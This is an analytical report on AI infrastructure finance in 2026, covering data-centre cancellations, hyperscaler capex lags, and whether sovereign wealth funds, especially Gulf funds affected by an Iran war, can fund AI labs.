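### Data-centre cancellations began before the falls

Developers have cancelled many data centres in 2026, but most of the known cases have other causes besides finance. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter. *美国数据中心股持续遭抛售 下半年20余个项目被取消* (财新网, 2026) counts more than 20 American projects cancelled between July and early November.

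The cancellations began well before share prices fell in the autumn. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that $130 billion worth of projects were cancelled or delayed in the first quarter and links this to local opposition. That figure includes delays, so it can't be compared directly with the $64 billion.

Between January and mid-October 2026, developers delayed, withdrew or failed to get approval for at least 47 large American projects, according to Financial Times figures cited by 郑. The reasons included slow permits, a lack of power and difficulty raising money. Slow permits and a lack of power affected some Stargate sites. Oracle warned partners that power for a project in New Mexico might arrive late, but kept its planned opening date.

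A single count of stopped projects can't separate these causes. A developer with no power connection will also have trouble finding a lender, and may blame either problem for giving up. The value of a cancelled project also isn't a direct measure of lost capex, because developers often propose more sites than they expect to build, and spending on a $10 billion project would have been spread over several years.

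### Meta cut its plans after its shares collapsed in 2022

Meta is the best recent example of a hyperscaler that changed its spending after investors objected. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes, so shareholders could not remove him or force him to change the spending.

On 26 October 2022, Meta forecast capex of $34–39 billion for 2023. Its shares fell about 25% the next day. They had already been falling for a year, as revenue shrank and the company spent heavily on virtual reality. Two weeks later, Meta announced 11,000 job cuts and lowered the top of its capex range to $37 billion. It lowered the range to $30–33 billion in February 2023 and $27–30 billion in July. It spent about $28 billion in 2023, about 23% less than the midpoint of its original forecast and less than in 2022.

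When Meta announced the February cut, its shares rose 23% in a day. A founder who can't be outvoted may still want a higher share price, because it makes him richer and helps the company hire and keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

The cuts probably had other causes besides the share price. Meta's revenue was falling, and its free cash flow had dropped almost to zero. It had also redesigned its data centres to make them cheaper to build, and it attributed part of the July reduction to delays that pushed spending into 2024. With weak sales, Meta might have cut spending even if its share price had held up.

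In the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, Meta's revenue grew 26%, and it raised the bottom of its capex range even though its free cash flow was negative. Managers can more easily defend spending to worried shareholders when revenue is growing. If revenue growth stopped, the 2022 case suggests that Meta could revise its plans within weeks, even with Zuckerberg in control.

### The telecom bust took longer

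In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, but many companies built as if it would double every few months. After the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, new carriers that depended on selling shares and risky bonds began to run out of money.

Equipment makers were affected later. In February 2001, eleven months after the Nasdaq's peak, Nortel, a leading supplier of fibre-optic equipment, halved its forecast of 30% sales growth for the year. Its sales instead fell by more than 40%. Cisco, which makes network equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold inventory that spring. American carriers' capital spending roughly halved between 2000 and 2003.

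A similar lag in 2026–27 would put the first clear drop in orders around the autumn of 2027, counting from the Nasdaq's October record, or around the spring of that year, counting from the chip index's June peak. These dates are only a rough guide, since one boom can't establish a typical lag.

The largest AI builders are also in a stronger position than the new carriers were. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have profitable businesses that existed before the boom, while many of the carriers had little revenue and could build only while they could borrow. CoreWeave and other indebted neoclouds are more like the carriers. The bust happened partly because lenders refused to supply more money, but also because the carriers had too few customers for the cable they had laid. Microsoft, by contrast, was still short of capacity in October 2026.

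### Signed contracts can hide a cut for a year

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. It had promised another $152 billion, mainly for leases that hadn't started. Some of this money will pay for energy and for equipment that Alphabet plans to sell, but much of it will go on computing capacity. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas, with rent starting in 2028, and in Louisiana, with rent starting in 2029. It remains bound by those agreements even if its share price falls.

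A company's spending may not fall much until several quarters after it cuts new projects. Suppose it pays for each project in six equal quarterly instalments, and the value of the projects it starts has been growing 70% a year. If it halves the value of new projects and holds it there, its spending hardly changes in the next quarter, because it is still paying for the larger projects it started in recent quarters. After three quarters, spending is about 6% lower than before the cut. It is 12% lower after four quarters and 32% lower after six.

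If the company holds the value of new projects flat, its spending keeps rising for five more quarters, by about 36% in total. Capex could therefore reach a record in 2027 even if the company decided in November 2026 to stop increasing the value of new projects.

Companies can cut spending on servers faster than spending on buildings, since they can order fewer chips for a data centre that is already under construction. But when chips are scarce, buyers often commit to orders early to secure supply, and they may have to pay a penalty to cancel.

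To meet their October guidance, Alphabet must spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and Meta $49–59 billion, both far more than they spent in the third quarter. If they miss, late deliveries will be a more likely explanation than investor pressure, because they placed most of the orders before the autumn. Their 2027 guidance, due with their next results early that year, will be a better test of investor pressure. A cut at a company with rising sales and available power would be the clearest sign yet that investors can restrain a hyperscaler. If guidance stays high, the amount of new contracts they sign in 2027 will matter more than how much they spend.

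## Is sovereign money large enough to matter?

Sovereign wealth funds own about $15 trillion of assets, according to the *2026 Annual Report* (2026) from Global SWF, a firm that tracks state-owned investors. They accumulated those assets over decades, so the amount they newly invest each year is a fairer comparison with annual capex. They invested about $180 billion in 2025 by the widest count, perhaps a quarter of it in technology, while Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $730 billion on capex in 2026.

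### Why most of the $15 trillion can't move

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the largest, with $2.1 trillion in March 2026. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026) shows that in June the fund held 72.1% of its money in shares, 25.8% in bonds, 1.6% in real estate and 0.5% in unlisted infrastructure. According to IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026), a survey of state funds' deals, the fund's private investments are mainly in property and infrastructure. The fund is therefore unlikely to lead a funding round at OpenAI.

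Buying a company's shares on the stock exchange doesn't pay for data centres, because the money goes to whoever sold the shares. Wealth funds and public pension funds already hold about $2.2 trillion of shares in seven large American technology companies, according to The Standard's *US draws bulk of state owned investment in 2025* (2026), a Reuters report. They could sell those shares to finance a lab, but someone else would have to buy them, and heavy selling would lower the share prices of the companies building most of the data centres.

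Politics also rules out some of the money. The China Investment Corporation has $1.57 trillion, and it and Norway's fund together hold about a quarter of the total. Patterson notes that Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from more than $55 billion in 2016 to about $3.8 billion in 2025, so American labs can't expect much Chinese money.

Other funds have obligations at home. Temasek had 41% of its portfolio in Singaporean companies in March 2025. The governor of Saudi Arabia's PIF said in April 2026 that the fund would cut international investments from 30% to 20% of its portfolio. For a fund of $925 billion, that is about $90 billion less invested abroad. Some of PIF's domestic money will still buy computing power, since its company Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030.

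Official pledges are a poor guide to how much the funds will invest. Saudi Arabia has promised to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States, Abu Dhabi $1.4 trillion and Qatar $500 billion. Spread over ten years, the full amount would be $290 billion a year, more than twice the $132 billion that all the world's state-owned investors put into the country across every industry in 2025.

### Two counts of what the funds invest in technology

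The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) publishes one of the two main counts of sovereign wealth fund investment. Its *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) covers only direct investments (stakes in particular companies or projects) that the funds disclosed. These totalled $36 billion to $75 billion a year from 2018 to 2025. About a quarter usually went into technology, which IFSWF divides into "bits" (software and other digital businesses, including AI labs) and "atoms" (data centres, hardware and the power behind them).

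Global SWF counted much more, with state-owned investors putting $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News.

| 2025 | IFSWF | Global SWF |
|---|---|---|
| Whose investments | sovereign wealth funds | wealth funds and public pension funds |
| All direct investment | about $70bn | $278bn |
| Technology | $18.3bn ($9.8bn bits, $8.5bn atoms) | $66bn (AI and digitalisation) |
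| Technology's share | 26% | 24% |

The two counts nearly agree on technology's share of direct investment. They disagree about how much direct investment there was.

Pension funds explain part of the difference. Global SWF includes Canada's eight largest, which invested $61 billion in 2025. Its figure for wealth funds alone is $180.3 billion, in 324 deals (EnterpriseAM, 2026). If wealth funds put the same 24% into technology, their share of the $66 billion was about $43 billion.

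Another part of the difference comes from the purchase of the games company Electronic Arts, which Global SWF counted as about $29 billion of investment by PIF. IFSWF can't have counted it at that value in 2025, because the deal alone would have pushed IFSWF's index of investment concentration above its published figure. The index is the sum of the squares of each industry's share of total investment, and it was 0.157 in 2025. A $29 billion deal would have been 41% of IFSWF's total and would have added 0.17 on its own.

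The remaining difference probably comes from deals that Global SWF found or estimated but IFSWF left out. Neither count includes money that reaches AI through outside fund managers or the stock market.

Global SWF's $66 billion also covers much more than AI. By its count, state-owned investors put only $21 billion into AI itself over the past six years. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala spent the most in 2025, with $12.9 billion going to AI and digitalisation, including $4.9 billion to AI alone. The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors* puts wider digital investment, including data centres, at $107.6 billion.

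Some of the $66 billion may not have been invested in 2025. Gulf News reports that Kuwait's fund invested $6 billion in AI and digitalisation that year, but The Times Kuwait gives the same $6 billion as the fund's digital investment over five years. The fund's direct investments in 2025 totalled $6.5 billion, so the five-year reading seems more likely. The $66 billion is best treated as a high estimate.

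IE University's survey gives a still larger figure of $118.5 billion for AI deals over the eighteen months to December 2025, but it usually counts the full value of any deal a state fund joined. For example, it includes all $13 billion of Anthropic's September 2025 round, although Singapore's GIC and Qatar's QIA supplied only part of it. The total therefore reflects the size of the deals and is little guide to how much the funds themselves paid.

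### How that compares with capex

If capex grew 70% to reach $730 billion in 2026, the four hyperscalers spent around $430 billion in 2025. IFSWF's $18 billion is about 4% of that, and Global SWF's $66 billion is about 15%. The share that added computing power may be below even 4%, because funds often buy stakes in existing data centres. But if all $8.5 billion of IFSWF's "atoms" had gone into new projects financed with 70% debt, it would have supported about $28 billion of construction, or between 6% and 7% of the hyperscalers' 2025 capex.

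State-owned investors put $143.6 billion into 366 deals in the first half of 2026, about the same pace as in 2025, according to Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026). The four hyperscalers spent roughly $305 billion on capex in the same six months. If a quarter of the state money went into technology again, that share was $36 billion, or 12% of the hyperscalers' capex.

The Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion in that half-year, and technology was their most popular sector. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) calls this an all-time high. But it is less than half of the $119 billion that Global SWF counted for the Gulf's seven main funds in 2025, so the record must be for a first half or leave out Electronic Arts. Almost half of the money went to the United States, so the funds had not pulled back from American deals as Patterson feared.

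Private investors supply far more money than sovereign investors. Investors put $430 billion into AI venture deals in the first half of 2026, according to EY's *Global AI investment hits record $430 billion in first half of 2026* (2026). The Gulf funds' entire $53.9 billion is an eighth of that. Anthropic's public offering raised more than state-owned investors put into AI and digitalisation in all of 2025, even by Global SWF's high estimate.

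### What another $100 billion a year would do

If sovereign wealth funds invested an extra $100 billion a year in AI infrastructure, their direct investment would rise by more than half from its 2025 level, with the whole increase going to one industry.

The table starts from capex of $730 billion in 2026 and compares growth of 70% a year, the recent capex trend, with 23%, the trend in the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. Capex had only just caught up with cash flow, so the slower path is close to what the companies could pay for from their own businesses. Outside investors would have to supply the difference between the two paths to keep capex on its recent trend.

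| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex growing 70% a year | $1,241bn | $2,110bn | $3,587bn |
| Capex growing 23% a year | $898bn | $1,104bn | $1,358bn |
| Gap | $343bn | $1,006bn | $2,229bn |
| Share filled by $100bn of state equity | 29% | 10% | 4% |
| Share filled by $100bn of state equity with 70% debt on top ($333bn) | 97% | 33% | 15% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Private investors would fill some of the gap, as they did in 2026, and cash flow would grow faster than 23% if the new data centres earned well. The 70% debt share is the AI Infrastructure Partnership's target, and many projects would not get that much debt.

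With borrowing, the extra state money would almost keep capex on trend for a year. Capex would rise 69% in 2027, to $1,231 billion. In 2028 it would rise only 17%, because the state contribution would be the same as in 2027.

The lenders would have to provide $233 billion a year, about three quarters of what the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to raise from AI-related bonds in 2026. If the $333 billion bought chips that last five years, and the debt cost 5.75%, as most of Anthropic's chip debt did in June, the borrower would owe lenders $55 billion a year. If the state wanted its own $100 billion back with a 12% return, the borrower would owe another $28 billion a year. If the state asked for nothing back, not even its capital, the chips would have to earn a third less, but revenue from customers would still have to cover the $55 billion a year owed to lenders.

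If lenders refused to add to their AI debt, the $100 billion would fill only 10% of the gap in 2028 instead of 33%.

To close the gap with 70% debt, states would have to put in about $103 billion in 2027, $302 billion in 2028 and $669 billion in 2029. The funds have enough assets to cover this, since the total is roughly 7% of their $15 trillion. But the 2029 amount alone is nearly four times what wealth funds invested directly in 2025. Global SWF projects that the funds' assets will grow about 8% a year, to $22.4 trillion by 2030, according to EnterpriseAM. If capex continued on its recent trend, it would take a larger share of those assets every year.

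### When a small share decides the outcome

A small contribution can matter a lot if the funding round would fail without it. Suppose a lab needs $20 billion to pay for computing it has already ordered, and private investors will supply $17 billion, but only if the lab raises the full amount. A state fund that adds $3 billion makes the whole $20 billion available. If the private investors would have invested anyway, the state fund adds only its own $3 billion. Outsiders can't tell from the finished round which of these happened.

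State funds have enough money to determine whether a round of that size succeeds. PIF's $29 billion for Electronic Arts would have covered the $20 billion that OpenAI was struggling to raise at the end of 2026, though that deal was exceptional and the average state investment in 2025 was about $0.5 billion. Funding a lab for long would be harder, because OpenAI alone expected to burn through $45 billion in 2026, slightly more than all wealth funds combined invested in technology in 2025.

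IE University makes a stronger claim, that since 2024 the largest AI funding rounds "no longer close without sovereign capital" and that private venture investors and pension funds can't finance them alone. Its evidence is how often state funds invest. They have backed 62% of private companies worth more than $50 billion, compared with 7% of those worth $1–2 billion. They joined 72 deals above $1 billion across all industries and made the largest equity commitment in 35 of them.

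That shows the funds are important investors, but not that the rounds would have failed without them. IE University's own figures suggest that the funds mostly join companies other investors already want. State funds joined 1,171 venture deals between 2020 and 2025, and 220 of those were in companies now worth more than $1 billion. In about five out of six of those 220 deals, the company had already passed $1 billion when the fund invested.

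A state fund's early commitment might persuade others to invest. IE University suggests that a group of state investors could signal stability and make later private financing easier to get. This is plausible for a data-centre developer whose lenders worry about who will cover the next cost overrun, but less so for Anthropic, which had no trouble finding investors.

State funds could also matter if private investors withdrew, but they too cut back in the last slump in technology investment, when interest rates rose after 2021. IFSWF counted 146 of their investments in digital businesses in 2021 and 50 in 2023. The value of these investments fell from $14.9 billion to $11.8 billion over the same period, then to $5.2 billion in 2024. Investment in data centres, hardware and power fell much less, from $11.4 billion in 2021 to $9.5 billion in 2024. If the funds behave the same way again, they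 will be a more reliable source of money for data-centre developers than for labs.

A fall in AI shares would also hurt the funds directly. A 12% drop in the $2.2 trillion of technology shares that wealth and pension funds hold would cost them $264 billion, almost as much as all state-owned investors put into direct deals in 2025. A fund that tries to keep private investments at a fixed share of its portfolio would then have to buy fewer of them. Another fund might instead support a lab partly to protect its shares in the lab's suppliers, but it would pay the full cost of the rescue and share the benefit with the suppliers' other shareholders.

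Most state money for AI also comes from only a few governments. Gulf funds supplied $13.4 billion (63%) of the $21.2 billion that state investors put into AI between 2020 and 2025. If worries about AI started a slump, the Gulf states' oil and gas income might be unaffected, and their funds could keep investing while others held back. But a world recession that also cut energy prices would leave them with less to invest just when the labs needed it.

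## Do sovereign funds ignore returns?

Almost every sovereign fund that invests in AI says it wants a good return, and most have invested accordingly. Some also serve their governments' other aims, but mainly through investments at home. A lab that depends on state money has more reason to worry that the state will need the money for something else.

### What each fund is for

Norway's fund invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad for future generations. Its mandate is to earn the highest return it can at an acceptable risk, and the government plans its spending assuming the fund will earn 3% a year above inflation. GIC invests Singapore's reserves abroad and judges itself by how far its returns beat global inflation over twenty years.

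Temasek also describes itself as a commercial investor, though it owns large stakes in national companies such as Singapore Airlines. In 2023 it cut the pay of its senior managers and the team behind a $275 million investment in FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed. The pay cuts are evidence that Temasek cares about returns.

The Gulf funds have more mixed aims. Mubadala wants profits but also helps Abu Dhabi build industries other than oil. MGX has to invest in AI and related technology but can still look for the most profitable deals in that field. PIF is the most openly strategic. Only one of the seven objectives in its 2026–2030 strategy explicitly mentions returns.

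The table draws on the funds' own reports, except for PIF's return, which comes from Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). The last column is a judgement.

| Fund | Main purpose | Published return | Type of investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | save oil and gas revenue | expects 3% a year above inflation | financial |
| GIC | protect and increase Singapore's reserves | 3.8% a year above inflation, 20 years to March 2025 | financial |
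| Temasek | earn long-term commercial returns | 7% a year, 20 years to March 2025 | mostly financial |
| QIA | invest gas revenue, diversify the economy | none | mostly financial |
| Mubadala | earn returns, diversify the economy | about 10% a year, five years to 2024 | mixed |
| MGX | invest in AI and related technology | none | mixed |
| PIF | develop the Saudi economy | 5.8% a year since 2017 | openly strategic |

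A fund with a low overall return won't necessarily accept a low return from AI. If it keeps half its money in bonds that pay 4% and half in private companies, where it requires 12%, it expects 8% overall, but it would still turn down an AI lab that offered 8%.

A fund can also apply different standards to different investments. PIF divides its holdings into three portfolios. The vision portfolio is meant to build new Saudi industries, the strategic portfolio holds important assets, and the financial portfolio is meant to maximise long-term returns. PIF could therefore accept a low return from a data centre in Riyadh and still want an ordinary return from shares in an American lab.

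Governments sometimes have strategic reasons to invest abroad too. In May 2025, when the United States agreed to let the Emirates import more advanced chips, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as their own. Suppose they put $10 billion into an American data centre that earns 8% a year when they could have earned 12% elsewhere. They would give up $400 million a year, which might be worth it for chips they couldn't otherwise buy. But a deal like this gives them a reason to accept low returns only on the amount they promised, and only while the United States restricts chip exports.

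### What the funds have said about a bubble

Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, gave the bluntest warning in August 2026, when he told an audience to prepare for a steep fall in the fund's value or, at worst, the loss of all of it. Companies used to face separate risks, he said, but now a single one could cause losses across much of the portfolio, according to Digi.no's *Tangen*. Meese (2026), in *Er det helt krise om KI-bobla sprekker?*, puts the fund's possible loss in a market collapse at 35%, or more than $700 billion.

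Norway's fund had already lost more than $160 billion, or 8% of its value, in just over four months, mostly on American shares, Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported in early November.

Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, thinks the country's sovereign fund has to take part in both the market's rises and its falls, according to *Frykter ikke boblesprekk* (Nag and Gjerde, 2026). The fund's rules require it to buy shares after a large fall to restore its target of about 70% in shares. That makes it a very patient investor, but its purchases of listed shares give AI labs almost no money.

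GIC has been more selective. In October 2025 its chief investment officer, Bryan Yeo, said there was something of a hype bubble in early-stage companies, where an AI label was enough to get a huge valuation. GIC had joined Anthropic's funding round a month earlier and later helped lead the next two. It evidently thought Anthropic was worth the price, unlike many younger companies.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, said in November 2026 that an AI winter was coming but could be a "nice pleasant winter". He also said access to capital was acceptable and the biggest challenge was getting enough compute (Stanciuc 2026, *Mubadala CEO*). This supports the view that finance isn't currently the main limit. But Mubadala has backed OpenAI and Anthropic through MGX, so he has an interest in predicting a mild winter.

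### Politicians and high prices

Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013), in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, studied more than 2,600 direct investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. They looked at whether politicians helped run each fund and whether it used outside managers. They measured how expensive an industry was by its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by yearly profit per share.

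Funds with politicians involved were much more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries with high price-earnings ratios, and those ratios fell over the following year. Funds with outside managers tended to buy into industries with lower ratios, which then rose. The funds as a group seemed to chase trends, investing more at home when domestic share prices were high and more abroad when foreign prices were high.

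Politicians may have accepted high prices for the sake of other aims, such as local jobs, or they may have been bad at choosing investments. In either case, a politically run fund would invest in a lab on generous terms during a boom, when the lab could raise money anyway, and might be less willing to invest in a slump.

The study can't establish how today's funds will behave. Its data end before the global financial crisis, and it measures prices for whole industries rather than individual deals. Politicians also don't join funds at random. A government that wants to develop local industry may put ministers on a fund's board to pursue that goal, so the goal could explain the fund's investments rather than the ministers' presence.

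More recent figures are consistent with trend chasing. The American share of the direct investments that IFSWF tracks rose from about 28% in 2021 to over 41% in 2025, while American stocks did well. GIC had 44% of its portfolio in the Americas in March 2024 and 53% two years later. But IFSWF also thinks funds were looking for safety as political tensions grew. And GIC's allocation to the Americas would have risen somewhat even if it had bought nothing, because the stocks it already owned there gained value.

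*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, by Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), covers about a thousand purchases of listed companies' shares by state funds. Share prices rose when a state fund announced a purchase, but less than when a comparable private investor did. This discount was larger when the fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Over the three years after the purchase, the companies' sales growth and return on assets declined. Frontier labs have avoided much of this risk so far, since none is known to have given a state fund a board seat.

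Kotter and Lel (2011) found in *Friends or Foes?* that sovereign funds preferred large, poorly performing companies in financial difficulty. If that preference still holds, a struggling lab might find a state investor when private investors hesitate.

In November 2007, after Citigroup had lost billions on American mortgages, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) invested $7.5 billion in the bank in exchange for 11% a year until the investment converted into ordinary shares. ADIA was willing to take a risk that others were avoiding, but it demanded a high return. The deal still went badly, because ADIA had agreed to convert at $31.83 a share or more, and Citigroup's shares were trading at around $4 when the conversions began in 2010. GIC and Temasek also put billions into Western banks in the winter of 2007–08, but no sovereign fund rescued Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

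OpenAI might get similar treatment if it needed help. A state fund would probably ask for a low share price or priority over other shareholders, and might refuse to invest again if the first investment lost money.

### The Vision Fund

The SoftBank Vision Fund shows how Gulf funds behaved when they backed a technology boom heavily. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, launched it in 2017 with almost $100 billion. Two state funds promised about 60% of the money, with $45 billion from PIF and $15 billion from Mubadala.

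The Vision Fund used it to buy large stakes in young companies, many of which were losing money. They included the taxi apps Uber and Didi and the office company WeWork. The cash let these companies cut prices and expand for years without making a profit. State money did loosen a financial limit in this case, at least for the companies SoftBank chose.

But PIF and Mubadala had cared enough about returns to protect themselves. Outside investors put about 62% of their money into preferred units, which paid 7% a year and ranked ahead of ordinary shares in the fund. If PIF's money was split the same way, about $28 billion of its $45 billion was earning 7%, or nearly $2 billion a year.

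PIF and Mubadala also objected to some of the prices. In late 2018 SoftBank was considering a $16 billion deal that would have given it most of WeWork. The two funds opposed the plan, and SoftBank invested a much smaller sum of its own money. WeWork failed to go public in September 2019 and went bankrupt four years later.

The Vision Fund reported a loss of about $18 billion for the year to March 2020. Its investments recovered in 2021, then lost much of their value again. The fund also owned nearly 5% of Nvidia in 2017 but sold the shares by early 2019, long before the company was worth trillions of dollars.

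In October 2018 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said PIF would put another $45 billion into a second Vision Fund, and that it wouldn't do so if the first had not been so profitable. SoftBank announced the second fund in 2019 and hoped to raise $108 billion. After WeWork's failure, neither PIF nor Mubadala joined, and SoftBank had to pay for the fund itself.

The two sovereign funds acted much like disappointed private investors. They left their money in the first fund, where the agreement tied it up for years, and declined to supply more. The losses may not have been the only reason, since Saudi Arabia had other uses for its money by then. A lab with a similar agreement could count on the money already promised, but not on further investment.

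### Digital investment fell after 2021

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Higher rates make distant profits less valuable, so investors who care about returns should become less willing to buy young technology companies. Rates should matter less to investors who want AI for national reasons. The table uses IFSWF's figures for digital investment ("bits") and physical investment ("atoms").

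| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital share of direct investment | 20.1% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| Digital investment | $14.9bn | $13.3bn | $11.8bn | $5.2bn | $9.8bn |
| Physical share of direct investment | 15.4% | 12.5% | 11.6% | 13.1% | 12.2% |

One property deal exaggerates the fall in the digital share in 2024. ADQ, an Abu Dhabi fund, spent $24 billion that year on the right to develop a new city in Egypt, which raised total investment and so reduced every other category's share. Without that deal, the digital share would have been nearly 11%. That is still about half the share in 2021, and the amount in dollars fell by 65%.

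The funds were slower to cut back than private investors. Global venture funding fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, according to the data company Crunchbase, while the funds' digital investment fell by 21%. They made far fewer deals, but the average deal grew from about $100 million to almost $240 million. They seem to have cut small investments first and kept funding a few large companies. In 2024, when venture funding had begun to recover, the funds' digital investment fell by more than half.

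This looks like the behaviour of patient investors who still care about returns, but there are other possible explanations. Companies that had raised plenty of cash in 2021 didn't need new funding rounds in 2023, so the funds had fewer opportunities to invest. Lower valuations also meant the same stake cost less. Digital investment includes ordinary software and internet companies, which may have had little strategic value to governments, so the funds might be more reluctant to abandon an AI lab.

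Still, there is little sign that the funds as a group have favoured technology regardless of price. Technology's share of their direct investment has stayed near a quarter since 2018, while technology companies, broadly defined to include Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, have grown to about half the value of the S&P 500.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Iraq and Kuwait together lost the capacity to export an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research centre. At $80 a barrel, losing that many exports for three months would cost about $49 billion in sales.

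On 11 March, Mills, Uppal and Maccioni reported for Reuters that three of the four largest Gulf economies were reviewing their sovereign investments. An unnamed Gulf official said the countries might sell assets or withdraw investment pledges. The discussions were between governments rather than funds, which suggests that the governments were worried about their own finances rather than the quality of the investments. The Emirates said publicly that its plans had not changed.

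Gulf funds kept investing despite the Iran war. The five largest spenders put almost $26 billion into deals from March to May, faster than their average pace over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). The National breaks the spending down by fund.

| Fund | Developed markets | Emerging markets |
|---|---|---|
| PIF | $2.4bn | $6.1bn |
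| Mubadala | $5.6bn | $0.3bn |
| ADIA | $1.6bn | $3.3bn |
| QIA | $3.4bn | $0.1bn |
| L'imad | $1.4bn | $1.2bn |

Much of this had nothing to do with AI. PIF spent $6 billion, nearly a quarter of the total, on Moonton, a Chinese video game maker. Some of the deals were probably also in preparation before the war, so the figures partly reflect prewar decisions.

There is less evidence about AI itself, but it supports the same conclusion. MGX, which is not in the table, invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic during the war, although neither lab disclosed how much it paid. QIA was the only one of the five funds in the table to slow its investing, by about $2 billion a quarter, but CSIS reports that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with the Canadian investor Brookfield is going ahead.

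Gulf funds invested $29.26 billion in technology and digital infrastructure in the first ten months of 2026, according to Al-Anba's *29 26 مليار دولار استثمارات الخليج بالتكنولوجيا* (2026). At that rate, the total for the year would be about $35 billion. Global SWF forecasts that the funds will invest $136 billion across all industries in 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*). If both figures are right, technology will make up about a quarter of the total, the same share that state investors gave it before the war.

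The forecast may be too high, because the funds invested $53.9 billion in the first half of the year and would need to invest about $82 billion in the second to meet it. But even without that increase, there would be no sign that the war had made them abandon AI.

The war may have made AI projects in the Gulf itself harder to finance. Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the region. Private companies will probably want a higher return for building there, or ask the state to bear more of the risk. That could use up state money that might otherwise have gone to American labs.

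### Why PIF pulled back

PIF plans to cut its international investments from 30% to 20% of its portfolio, but the war was probably not the main reason. Patterson considers the cut more a structural change than a reaction to the war. According to Steptoe, a law firm that analysed the new strategy, PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, said the fund had begun to reassess its priorities before the fighting started. He now divides projects into "must-haves" and "good-to-haves". PIF has cancelled billions of dollars of contracts for Trojena, a mountain resort, and construction of The Line, a planned desert city, has almost stopped.

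PIF grew mainly because the government gave it assets, including a 16% stake in the oil company Aramco worth about $320 billion. Those transfers have stopped, and the fund increasingly borrows to make new investments. In AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction*, Tim Callen, a former head of the International Monetary Fund's mission to Saudi Arabia, estimates that PIF lost 4.4% on its assets in 2025, largely because Saudi shares did badly. PIF reduced its holdings of American listed shares from $27 billion to $13 billion that year, though some of the shares may have moved to other companies it owns.

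The position worsened in November, when Houthi forces from Yemen, allied with Iran, struck PIF's headquarters twice. On the day of the second attack, the government announced a 2027 budget with a deficit of about $51 billion, according to *Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026). Callen told Hancock that PIF would have to focus on projects with higher returns because it pays higher interest on its borrowing. A strategic fund that used to accept low returns may therefore have to behave more like a private investor when its government stops giving it money.

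PIF is sharing the cost of its AI plans with Aramco, another state company. On 1 November it sold Aramco 49% of Humain, and Aramco is due to put $2.6 billion into Humain this year. At the price of Anthropic's chip deal in June, the chips for Humain's planned 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $66 billion, so Aramco's contribution would pay for about 4% of them. Saudi Arabia still wants the computing power, but it will need lenders, customers or foreign partners to pay for most of it.

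### The state's own budget

Private investors usually stop funding AI when they expect poor returns. A state fund may also stop because its government needs the money to cover a deficit, fight a war or repair damaged oil terminals, even when AI companies are doing well.

This happened in 2020, when the pandemic cut oil prices. Kuwait's government nearly emptied the reserve fund that covers its budget, and raised cash by selling assets from it to the country's other sovereign fund. But that year Saudi Arabia moved $40 billion from its central bank to PIF, which bought shares in foreign companies while prices were low. Whether a crisis leaves a fund with more money or less depends on what its government decides.

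Diego López, who founded Global SWF, expected a long war to reduce overseas investment in a similar way. He told Semafor in April that Kuwait's fund and ADIA might have to support their governments' budgets, and that other funds might have to help airlines or pay for weapons production. He also thought some funds, especially Mubadala, might take the chance to buy cheaply.

Money that depends on oil revenue can still be useful to a lab. Suppose private investors and Gulf states each have a one-in-five chance of pulling back in any given year. If the two risks are unrelated, both groups will pull back in the same year only once every 25 years on average.

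In practice, sovereign funds and hyperscalers face related risks. Saudi Arabia pegs its currency to the dollar, so its interest rates broadly follow American ones. When American rates rise, hyperscalers and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund both pay more to borrow. Many Gulf funds also own American technology shares, which would lose value in an AI slump. These states have far less to invest than private investors do.

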